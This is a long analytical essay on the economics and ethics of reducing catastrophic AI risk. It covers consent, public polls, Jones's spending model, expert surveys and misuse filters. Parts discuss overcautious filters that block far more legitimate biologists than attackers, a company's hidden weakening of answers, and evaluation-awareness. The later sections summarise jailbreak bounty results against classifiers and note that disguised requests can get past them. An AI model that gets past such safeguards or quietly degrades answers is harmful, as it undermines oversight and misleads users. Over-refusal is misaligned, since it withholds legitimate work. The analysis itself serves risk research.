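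The 2003 essay also has a section on the person-affecting view. On that view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. If some people alive now might live long enough to enjoy the benefits of advanced technology, speed matters to them too, and they have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, a tradeoff the 2026 model quantifies.

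### Do people who may never exist count?

A common objection is that extinction harms only the people alive at the time, because someone who is never conceived loses nothing.

Taken strictly, this view has trouble with ordinary cases. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, and so changes which people are born. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly and it injures people 300 years from now. Under a safer policy, different people would have been born, so if the injured people's lives are still worth living, the careless policy has made none of them worse off. Yet most of us think it was wrong. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. A defender of the view can answer that we owe decent conditions to whoever will exist, but have no duty to ensure that anyone exists.

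That answer is more plausible, but it faces an objection. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but agony. If the prospect of a terrible life is a reason not to create someone, it is odd that the prospect of a wonderful life is no reason to create them. The usual defence is that the suffering child would have a complaint, whereas a happy child who is never born will not. Philosophers still disagree about whether this defence succeeds.

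Simply adding up lives also implies that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. One can avoid this conclusion and still give future people some weight. Bostrom's argument requires only that a significant part of what matters grows with the number of good lives. He also assumes that future lives would be good, which he considers a modest assumption because most people's lives already seem worth living. That assumption seems less safe if AI could help a tyranny last forever.

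Surveys suggest that people's views on how bad extinction would be can change. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite an experiment in which 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's.

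Giving future people some weight, but much less than full weight, seems the most defensible position. In one reader's version of Bostrom's 2026 model, even partial weight lengthened the wait from months to years.

### What present people have reason to pay for

Shulman and Thornley think that governments can't base policy on Bostrom's 2003 argument, whether or not it is sound, because acting on it would require too much sacrifice. It could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, whose residents would live in isolation in case they had to rebuild civilisation. It could also justify paying researchers large salaries to avoid technologies that carry only a very small risk. A government that adopted such policies would lose most of its voters.

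They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more prevention than governments now pay for. Their example is a ten-year US programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing up to $400 billion. They assume it lowers the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of that, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation used, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of that goes to Americans already alive.

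Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, which they defend only by calling it a low bar. The programme would break even at 0.062 percentage points, or about a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe over the next decade. Nearly all the money would go to protection against pandemics, such as vaccines and wastewater monitoring. Only about $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and that part would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

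Shulman and Thornley also expect this policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a far more expensive one, because the best measures pass the ordinary test and each further measure has less risk left to reduce. For example, if monitoring for new pathogens has already halved a 1% risk, safer laboratories that would have removed half a percentage point remove only a quarter of a point. For projects that mainly help future generations, such as refuges, Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend what citizens are willing to give. At $5 a year per American, that is $1.65 billion a year.

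This argument is convincing for spending, where the burden on present people is small. It is less convincing for delay, which can lead to millions of deaths among them. Their interests alone could justify a delay, but only if it lowered the risk enough to make up for those deaths. Whether future people count may therefore matter much more for deciding when to launch powerful AI than for deciding how much to spend on safety.

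### May a company risk other people's lives?

A company's owners, staff and customers gain most directly from a new model, while a catastrophe could kill people who have never used AI. Experts in the Delphi study likewise rated users and the public as the most vulnerable, and developers and governments as the most responsible.

Suppose that releasing a model would save 2 million lives through better medicine but raise the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, an expected loss of 800,000 lives. The expected net gain is 1.2 million lives, but that alone doesn't entitle the company to release the model without permission. A surgeon can't operate on a competent adult without consent, however good the odds. Researchers running a drug trial must tell volunteers about the risks and let them leave. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without asking, but in that case there is no time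 to wait, and the person who bears the risk also gets the benefit. A developer choosing a release date can usually wait long enough for a government to decide, and it has a financial stake in the decision.

Hazardous industry is a closer comparison, since governments allow chemical plants without asking each neighbour for permission. They license the plant, inspect it, limit the danger and make the owner pay for damage. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, uses a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year as a guide to the highest risk that industry may impose on members of the public.

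The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply a higher risk than that if AI progress is fast. Its 5% chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies by 2050 gives each person a risk of 0.5% or more over about 24 years, or at least 1 in 4,800 a year. With slow progress, the panel's 1% gives at least 1 in 24,000 a year, which may fall within the British limit. These figures are for the whole AI industry, not one company, and they are far less reliable than figures for chemical plants. But while a chemical company can compensate victims or their families after an accident, no AI company could pay for a billion deaths, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to be careful. That strengthens the case for requiring permission in advance.

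Withholding AI also burdens people who never agreed to it. A patient with ALS may die before a safer model arrives. A company that holds back its model at least leaves this patient no worse off than before. But a government that bans the model stops a willing developer from helping a willing patient, so it owes the patient a justification. Still, patients can accept the risk of an experimental drug only for themselves. If the treatment depends on releasing an AI that might kill everyone, they cannot consent on other people's behalf.

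In Bostrom's model, the very ill should want powerful AI launched immediately, while the young and healthy should want a long wait. The risk therefore can't be justified on the grounds that everyone would accept it in their own interest, though that argument might work if delay and deployment affected everyone alike. Giving priority to the old and sick, as Bostrom considers doing, favours one group over the other. Requiring everyone's consent wouldn't settle the matter either, because each person could veto both the launch and the delay.

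A good expected value is not enough to justify imposing a serious risk on everyone. Someone accountable to the people at risk should also approve it first, after hearing from those whom a delay would harm. Elected governments come closest to meeting this condition, but the US government is accountable only to Americans, who make up about 4% of the people an American company's model could kill.

### What people want

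Polls show whether the public would choose the pace that developers have set, though they are no substitute for consent. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) asked about speed. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) and a Harris poll in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) asked people to choose between caution and progress. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* (2025) covers a YouGov poll.

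| Poll | Respondents | Question or proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Speed of AI development in the US | 64% too quick, about 25% right, 8% too slow |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Speed at which AI is advancing | 63% too quick, 19% right, 2% too slow, 16% not sure |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Americans | Strict regulation because of potential risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
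| Axios, May 2025 | Americans | Fast development to speed breakthroughs, even at the price of mistakes | 23% in favour |
| Slashdot, February 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Proof of safety before release; a ban on "smarter-than-human" AI | 87% and 60% in favour |

Few people in any of these polls want AI to go faster. In AP-NORC's US poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too fast. President Trump opposes a slowdown because it might give China an advantage, Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). But in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

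The answer "too fast" doesn't show how much slower people want AI to go, or what they would give up to slow it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. A more detailed survey of 2,000 US adults, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found that nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. Yet 83% called curing diseases a good reason to build AI as capable as human experts.

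The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published that survey, and its format may have made agreement too easy. Among people who work in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, but 52% also supported unrestricted development, so some must have backed both. Answers to questions that force a choice are better evidence, and they also favour caution. None of the questions above measures how many years of medical progress people would trade for a given cut in risk.

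Older people are the most cautious, although in Bostrom's model they have the most to gain from faster AI development. In the Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers favoured slower development, compared with 63% of millennials. YouGov (2026) found that 28% of Americans under 45 and 18% of older Americans thought the pace was about right. Respondents were probably thinking of the AI they know rather than a superintelligence that could make them young again.

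International surveys rarely ask how fast AI should be developed, but they suggest Americans are unusually pessimistic about it. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that in a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries reported by GZERO Media (2026), just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. The rest of the world may not want AI slowed as much as Americans do.

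### Should AI executives set the pace?

Amodei's call for companies to slow down matches what most Americans say they want. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) to letting the industry run the slowdown. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. He thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them when they get in its way.

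Karpf's best example is Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators desks and employee-like access at each company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and they face large fines if they refuse. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators paid a fifth of that would soon apply to work there, while those paid a similar amount would depend on the industry's money. He compares the plan to the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop its accounting fraud.

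Defenders of the executives can reply that only the companies know what their models can do and what they plan to train next. Officials without this knowledge might restrict harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Karpf partly concedes this when he warns that badly paid outsiders would be "utterly outmatched". The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for instance, relied on one of OpenAI's models to read most of the records.

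But knowing the most about a product doesn't entitle a company to make the final decision, though it is a good reason for the company to give evidence. Drug companies know their own drugs best, yet they still have to submit their trial results to the FDA and wait for its decision. AI companies' knowledge also has limits, as OpenAI's slow response to that attack showed.

Finding a better decision-maker is harder. Only 9% of Britons in the YouGov poll trusted technology executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation, but only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. That was the lowest share of any country in a survey cited in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, where the average was 54%. Respondents to the Bryson Gillette survey most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, followed by national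 regulators, independent scientific bodies and then technology companies. Scientific organisations can judge evidence, but they can't order a company to stop. Karpf is right that this power has to come from governments, which will need well-paid experts of their own to use it sensibly.

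## How much should be spent on reducing the risk, and on what?

A country could spend far too much or far too little on safety research, outside testing and expert regulators. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that someone will build powerful AI and asks how much of its income a country should spend to make a catastrophe less likely. He again counts only people already alive.

Jones starts by comparing AI with Covid-19. The US gave up nearly 4% of its GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice could be reasonable. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount to give up for Covid-19, so he builds a model to work out the right amount for AI.

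### Jones's spending rule

Suppose each person has an income y and spends x of it on reducing the risk, which leaves c = y − x to consume. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. For those who survive, the rest of life is worth V, and the factor β discounts it because it lies in the future. People choose x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V.

Spending one more dollar costs u′(c) in lost consumption. It lowers the risk by −δ′(x), and avoiding extinction is worth β × V. At the best level of spending, the cost and the gain are equal:

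u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by u′(c) × c gives the rule:

x/c = η × δ × v.

The left side is the ratio of safety spending to consumption. On the right, η is the effectiveness of spending (the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%), δ is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

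For a cautious estimate, Jones takes a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01. That is a pessimistic view of what money can do, since even a hundredfold increase in spending would lower the risk only from 1% to about 0.955%. The rule still gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

Jones then lets effectiveness change with the amount spent. In his main case, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The danger comes after ten years, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year until then, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

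| Assumption | Yearly spending, share of GDP | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
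| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Spending is lower than in the main case if money is either much less or much more effective at reducing the risk. If money barely reduces the risk, little of it is worth spending, and if it is very effective, a smaller sum achieves most of the reduction.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did too little to reduce it. In the main case, the best level would drop to zero if the risk were 0.1% or if spending were a fifth as effective.

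### Ten years of spending at the price of one

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with Jones's own estimate of what safety is worth. He calculates that removing all the removable risk in the main case would be worth about 60% of one year's income. Paying 15.8% a year for ten years would remove only two thirds of that risk. That reduction is worth about 40% of a year's income but would cost 158%, about four times as much.

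The cause appears to be a mismatch of time periods. Jones's formula counts ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption as the cost. If both cover ten years, the main case justifies no spending, because even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. The risk would have to be about 2.4% to justify any spending. Spending 8.3% of GDP would require a risk of 5% instead of 0.5%, and spending 15.8% would require 10% instead of 1%.

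The simulations use the same formula, so their 8.1% average is also too high. They therefore give weaker support than they appear to for Jones's best-known recommendation, to spend at least 1% of GDP. That would be more than $310 billion a year for the US, according to Gilson (2026).

A smaller version of Jones's cautious estimate still holds. At a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, safety spending is worth 1.8% of one year's consumption in total, or about $1,000 a person. Spread over ten years, that is $100 a person each year, or $33 billion a year for 330 million Americans.

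This estimate supports spending $33 billion a year, while the corrected main case supports spending nothing, even though both start from the same 1% risk. They make different assumptions about the first few billion dollars. In this estimate, a constant effectiveness of 0.01 means that early spending does a lot of good and later spending does much less. In the main case, every dollar, including the first, removes the same tiny share of the remaining removable risk. The cautious estimate seems more realistic in this respect, since researchers can usually try the most promising ideas first.

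### How much would another $10 billion have to achieve?

Nobody has a reliable total for current spending on AI safety, because much of the work takes place inside AI companies and some of it also improves their products. Training a model to follow instructions, for instance, makes it both safer and easier to sell. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* puts Jones's recommended range at roughly $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the US. If actual spending is more than a thousand times lower, as the title claims, it is below $290 million using the bottom of that range, or below $1.5 billion using the top. The comparison is rough, and the post was written with the help of AI. Taken at face value, it would mean that even the cautious estimate of $33 billion is at least 20 times current spending.

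A more useful calculation is how far extra spending would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose the US spent another $1 billion a year for ten years. If each life is valued at $10 million, the $10 billion would have to save 1,000 American lives on average. Extinction would kill all 330 million Americans, so a 1 in 330,000 chance of preventing it would be enough. Under Shulman and Thornley's stricter assumptions, the same spending would need a 1 in 65,000 chance.

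Both chances sound easy to achieve, but in Jones's main case, spending $10 billion would have only about a 1 in 900,000 chance of preventing extinction. No experiment could tell these chances apart. Whether the spending is a good investment depends on tractability, which is η in Jones's rule, and he had to assume its value.

The answer also depends on whose benefits are counted. A 1 in 900,000 chance of preventing extinction would save about 370 Americans on average, at $27 million each, which is too expensive by the usual standard. The same chance would save about 9,000 people worldwide, at roughly $1.1 million each. A country that counts only its own citizens will turn down safety work that is well worth its cost to the world, and a company that counts only its own losses will turn down even more.

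### Is safety spending separate from AI development?

The economist Danial Lashkari discussed the paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research network. In his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, he praises Jones for taking on an important question despite the lack of data, but doubts that the comparison with Covid-19 holds. The deaths from Covid-19 and the cost of staying at home were plain to see. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what spending to reduce it would achieve. Climate change may be a closer comparison, although its trends are easier to predict. Lashkari puts US spending on limiting and preventing climate change at about 0.6–1.2% of GDP.

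He also questions whether a country can choose its safety spending separately from its pace of AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how companies develop AI. Jones himself suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, which would make new models more expensive to train. Any safety budget therefore leaves out some of the downside of safety measures, which is that AI arrives later or is less useful. It may also leave out some of the benefit, if the tax slows a dangerous race.

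Lashkari adds that people may be averse to ambiguity, meaning that they dislike unknown probabilities more than known ones. A government could allow for this by judging each policy under the worst probabilities it considers plausible. Whether this justifies spending more depends on what is uncertain. Under this approach, the government should spend a lot if the worst plausible case is a high risk that money can reduce, but nothing if it is a high risk that no amount of money can reduce.

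In an October 2025 report, RAND, a US policy research organisation, took the opposite approach and examined what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. This is a better use of cost-benefit analysis when nobody knows how well a measure works, because it gives experts a minimum to debate.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that AI agents cause $10 billion in damage, an average loss of $1 billion a year. A prevention programme that costs $250 million a year must cut that chance by at least a quarter to pay for itself. An emergency plan that costs $50 million a year needs to reduce the damage by only 5%, and it could help whatever the cause of the incident. But the plan would be worth nothing in a disaster that left nobody to carry it out, so the case for prevention is strongest for the worst risks.

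Smaller disasters also matter in these calculations. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND researcher cites scenarios in which AI incidents cost from millions of dollars to billions or more, all well short of a global catastrophe. If such incidents became common, their combined cost could cancel out much of what people gain from AI. A measure that prevents them can therefore pay for itself regardless of the tiny probabilities in Jones's model.

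### Which measures do experts favour?

Experts may have a good idea of which measures would help even if they can't say by how much. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that developers could take. The experts worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. They said whether they agreed each measure would effectively reduce risk in four areas: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and weapons and other serious threats to public health. They then picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

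Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most agreement among the experts, at 70–91% depending on the area. Agreement was 70–86% for risk assessments before release and 62–87% for outside audits of models. Nearly two thirds of the experts put outside audits among their ten choices. At least 91% considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. They considered identity checks on users and "unlearning", which tries to remove a dangerous ability from a trained model, the least feasible.

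The experts' backgrounds seem to have made little difference to the most popular choices. Uuk and colleagues report strong agreement across fields on incident reporting, risk assessments and outside audits. But only six of the experts (7.9%) came from industry, about half the share the researchers had hoped for, so the survey can't show whether people who work at AI companies think differently. About 40% came from universities and another 40% from non-profits, where people may worry more about AI and have less experience of putting such measures into practice.

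People's backgrounds may affect which measures they favour. In a preliminary survey at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies AI safety, 15 people rated a longer list of 37 measures. They most favoured red lines that would halt development or release if a model crossed them, followed by having a significant share of a company's staff work on safety. The experts in the main survey had less faith in measures that a company carries out by itself, including investment in safety, without independent oversight.

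Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, found much less optimism. In January and February 2025, they asked 24 US experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The experts doubted that most were desirable or feasible, and grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They saw the most promise in incentives to find and disclose risks and in voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors came last.

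The two studies reached different conclusions about audits largely because their experts answered different questions. Uuk and colleagues told their experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. The RAND experts had to judge whether anything like that would happen in the US, and they thought comprehensive federal action unlikely for the next five to ten years. Audits could be very effective and still be a poor choice if no government will require them. Disclosure did well in both studies, which makes it the safer choice while the politics remain uncertain.

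Both surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face and the US government's June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models. Officials have now stepped in quickly at least once, so some of the RAND experts' pessimism may be out of date. The attack strengthens the case for reporting, since OpenAI had missed the significance of an early warning sign.

### Agreement is not a measured effect

The share of experts who agree that a measure would help, such as the 91% who agree on incident reporting, doesn't show how much it would reduce the risk. A measure can win wide agreement because it is sure to do a little good. Suppose everyone agrees that reporting would cut a risk by 2%, and that only 40% of experts think a new alignment method would work but they expect it to halve the risk. If the experts' views are a fair guide to the odds, the method would cut the risk by 20% on average, ten times as much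 as reporting.

The experts also didn't have to consider the measures' costs or other drawbacks. Uuk and colleagues warn that agreeing with a measure doesn't mean supporting its adoption. Someone could accept that a ban on risky uses would reduce harm and still oppose it because it would stop too much useful work. Neither survey asked people to divide a research budget between, say, better monitoring of AI agents and better ways to inspect what a model has learned. The Delphi study doesn't help with that choice either, because it didn't ask about tractability.

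Some of the favoured measures have worked in other industries. Several experts compared incident reporting with the system used in aviation, where pilots and airlines report near misses as well as accidents. But investigators know fairly well what makes an aircraft crash, and planes fly often enough to show whether a change has helped. AI developers would have far fewer serious incidents to learn from, and the next model may fail in a new way. One expert also warned that important reports could be missed if too many came in.

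### Comparing the main kinds of measure

The table compares the main options by what people would give up for them as well as by the evidence that they work.

| Measure | Main risk addressed | Evidence that it works | Benefits forgone | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and monitoring of agents | Loss of control | Tests can count cheating, but its link to catastrophe is unknown | Staff and computing power that could serve users | Developers, governments, charities |
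| Filters and limits on access | Misuse | Developers can measure what filters block, but not how many attacks they prevent | Blocked research and other legitimate work | Developers |
| Risk assessments and outside audits | Misuse, loss of control | Most experts agree they would help, but models can recognise tests | Later releases | Developers, auditors, governments |
| Incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers | All | Widest expert agreement for reporting, and success in aviation | Very few | Developers, governments |
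| Protection of models from theft | Misuse | Mixed expert ratings | Slower work inside companies | Developers, governments |
| Controls on chips and cloud computing | Misuse | Economic analysis suggests they buy limited time | Less AI for restricted users | Governments, cloud companies |
| Vaccines, disease monitoring and secure software | Misuse | They already work against ordinary outbreaks and attacks | Very few | Governments, businesses |
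| Emergency plans | Loss of control, accidents | Little experience with AI | Very few until needed | Governments, developers, infrastructure operators |
| Slower development or a pause | Loss of control, racing | Models that assume a rate of safety progress | Possibly millions of lives for each year of delay | Governments, developers acting together |

The evidence for most of these measures is weak, but they differ enormously in what the public would give up for them. Incident reporting does not keep medicine from anyone, so it is worth having even if it reduces the risk only slightly. A one-year delay that led to 6.2 million deaths would have to cut extinction risk by 0.08 percentage points to make up for them. That is about 260 times the cut that would justify spending $10 billion on safety research, even if the benefits of the research are counted only in American lives.

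Even cheap measures need someone to require them. CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, warns that voluntary information sharing between AI companies and the US government already faces obstacles and will probably be insufficient as openness costs the companies more. A company that reports a serious failure may lose customers while a rival that hides one does not. The incentives the RAND experts favoured, such as legal protection for researchers who disclose flaws, could help, but a law requiring every developer to report such failures would remove more of the advantage of staying silent.

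Some measures are worth more in combination. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* concludes that export controls and rules on cloud access only delay dangerous AI abilities, and that governments should use this time to build other defences. These include controls on whatever else an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the AI becomes easy to get. For a biological weapon, that could mean laboratory materials. A government that pays for the export and cloud controls but not the other defences would bear the cost of the delay and get little for it.

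Governments and AI companies can leave some of the work to others. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) suggests that employers, unions, charities and local groups could retrain workers and prepare communities for shocks caused by AI. Emergency planning is harder to delegate. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for comprehensive protocols for cases in which people fail to contain an AI system, since a failure could spread through several essential services at once.

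Part of any safety budget should go towards finding out which measures work. Suppose a government programme costs $30 billion and is equally likely to bring $100 billion in benefits or none. Going ahead would gain $20 billion on average. If a study could show beforehand whether the programme would work, the government could avoid wasting $30 billion half the time. The average gain would rise to $35 billion, so the study would be worth up to $15 billion.

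For some measures, useful studies would cost far less than that. A developer could give the same tasks to agents with and without a new monitoring system, and count how often they break out of their test environment and how soon anyone notices. It could ask outside experts to predict the results first, which would show how far to trust their opinions about measures that nobody can test. These experiments would measure the effect only on small failures, so someone would still have to judge how far the results apply to a catastrophe.

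## What do safeguards on models achieve, and what do they cost users?

Good and bad uses of biology are hard to tell apart because a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker may ask the same question. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Developers still try to separate good uses from bad ones with safeguards that withhold dangerous help and leave the rest of the model in use. The public loses far less this way than it would from a pause in development, but the safeguards also stop some useful work.

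### Refusal training, filters and monitoring

Developers first train the model to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding it when it does. This needs no extra computing once the model is in use, but it can fail in unfamiliar settings. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that new tests had found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 easier to misuse in some tasks where they operated a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). In some cases the models gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. Customers were already using Opus 4.5, so earlier tests had missed the problem.

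A filter is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks questions and answers. Anthropic builds one by writing rules about which content is dangerous, turning those rules into training examples and training the filter on the examples.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that needs less computation. It first applies a simple formula to numbers that the model already computes while writing an answer, which adds almost no computation. This check flags about 5.5% of exchanges as suspicious and sends them to a second AI system, which reads the question and answer together.

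Account monitoring works more slowly. Investigators and automated systems look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, then close accounts and warn the authorities.

### How well do filters work?

Anthropic offered bounties to people who could get past its filters and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the table, a gap in the filters is serious if one attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

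| Filter | Attack attempts | Serious gaps found | Share of all traffic flagged | Computing cost, oldest filter = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One check on both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two AI systems in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Formula first, then an AI system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

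Newer filters add much less computing than older ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that an early filter added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. If the oldest filter in the table adds about the same amount, the newest adds less than 1%.

The evidence for better security is weaker. At the oldest filter's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious gaps on average, with about a 12% chance of turning up one or none. Experts outside the bounty programme also found attacks on the third filter that worked across most of the dangerous questions, although this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

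Cunningham and colleagues also replayed about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attackers. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the formula when it worked alone. Real attackers would change their approach after failing, so they would probably succeed more often. The formula flagged harmless scientific questions more often than a separate AI filter did.

An attack that gets past the safeguards can still leave the attacker with a worse model. In one test, two ways of disguising requests cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The gap between the two suggests that a clever attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

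### Why a filter blocks more biologists than attackers

The newest filter's 0.05% rate is measured across all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons or biology. If 5% of questions concern biology and nearly all the filter's mistakes are on those questions, it wrongly flags about 1% of them. A biologist who asks 200 questions a month would have about two wrongly flagged.

Suppose 100,000 biologists and 10 attackers each ask a model one important question, and a filter blocks 95% of the attackers and 1% of the biologists. On average, it blocks 9.5 attackers and 1,000 biologists, so more than 99% of the people it blocks are harmless.

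The filter may still be worth having. If each blocked biologist loses $1,000 worth of work, the total is $1 million, or about $105,000 for each attacker stopped. If a life is valued at $10 million, stopping an attacker has to prevent only about 0.01 deaths on average to justify that loss. It would do so if the attacker had a 1 in 100 million chance of using the answer to kill a million people.

Broad filters, like Fable 5's at launch, are harder to justify. If a filter stopped all 100,000 biologists and all 10 attackers, stopping each attacker would cost $10 million, and the required chance would rise to 1 in a million. Losing medical advances could raise it much further. If one of the 1,000 projects blocked by the narrow filter would have saved 1,000 lives, and nobody ever took it up again, the required chance would be about 1 in 10,000. More often, a blocked biologist can use a weaker model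 or another company's, so the work is only delayed.

Building a weapon takes many answers, and a disguise that gets one dangerous question past the safeguards may work again on others. If each question instead had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would get eight answers in a row only about once in 26 billion attempts. Because the chances are not independent, Anthropic's testers looked for a single method that would unlock most of the questions.

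These sums hold only if the attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. Bede (2026), in *Asking open models about molecular biology*, put a question about preparing patient samples for DNA analysis to several models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused. Four leading open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, all answered. A molecular biologist gave the best of their answers 85%, against 75% for Claude Opus 5, and one of the four answers cost five cents. This was only one question, and the colleague who wrote it also graded the answers. Even so, the refusal inconvenienced a researcher and would not have stopped an attacker.

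The case for filters is stronger where the leading models are ahead. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the beginners' conversations from the 2025 biology trial. A 2026 model recommended the right DNA fragments and the right way to join them, which the older models had often got wrong. Each dangerous answer that gets past a filter is therefore more useful to an attacker than it was a year ago.

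Users lose more when a restriction is hidden, because they may rely on a deliberately weakened answer when they could have switched to another model after a visible refusal. Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models, and at first didn't tell users when this happened. Fortune (2026) reported that after complaints, Anthropic made the limits visible and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff".

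### What monitoring catches, and when

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, hackers used Claude against more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. In another, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack further victims.

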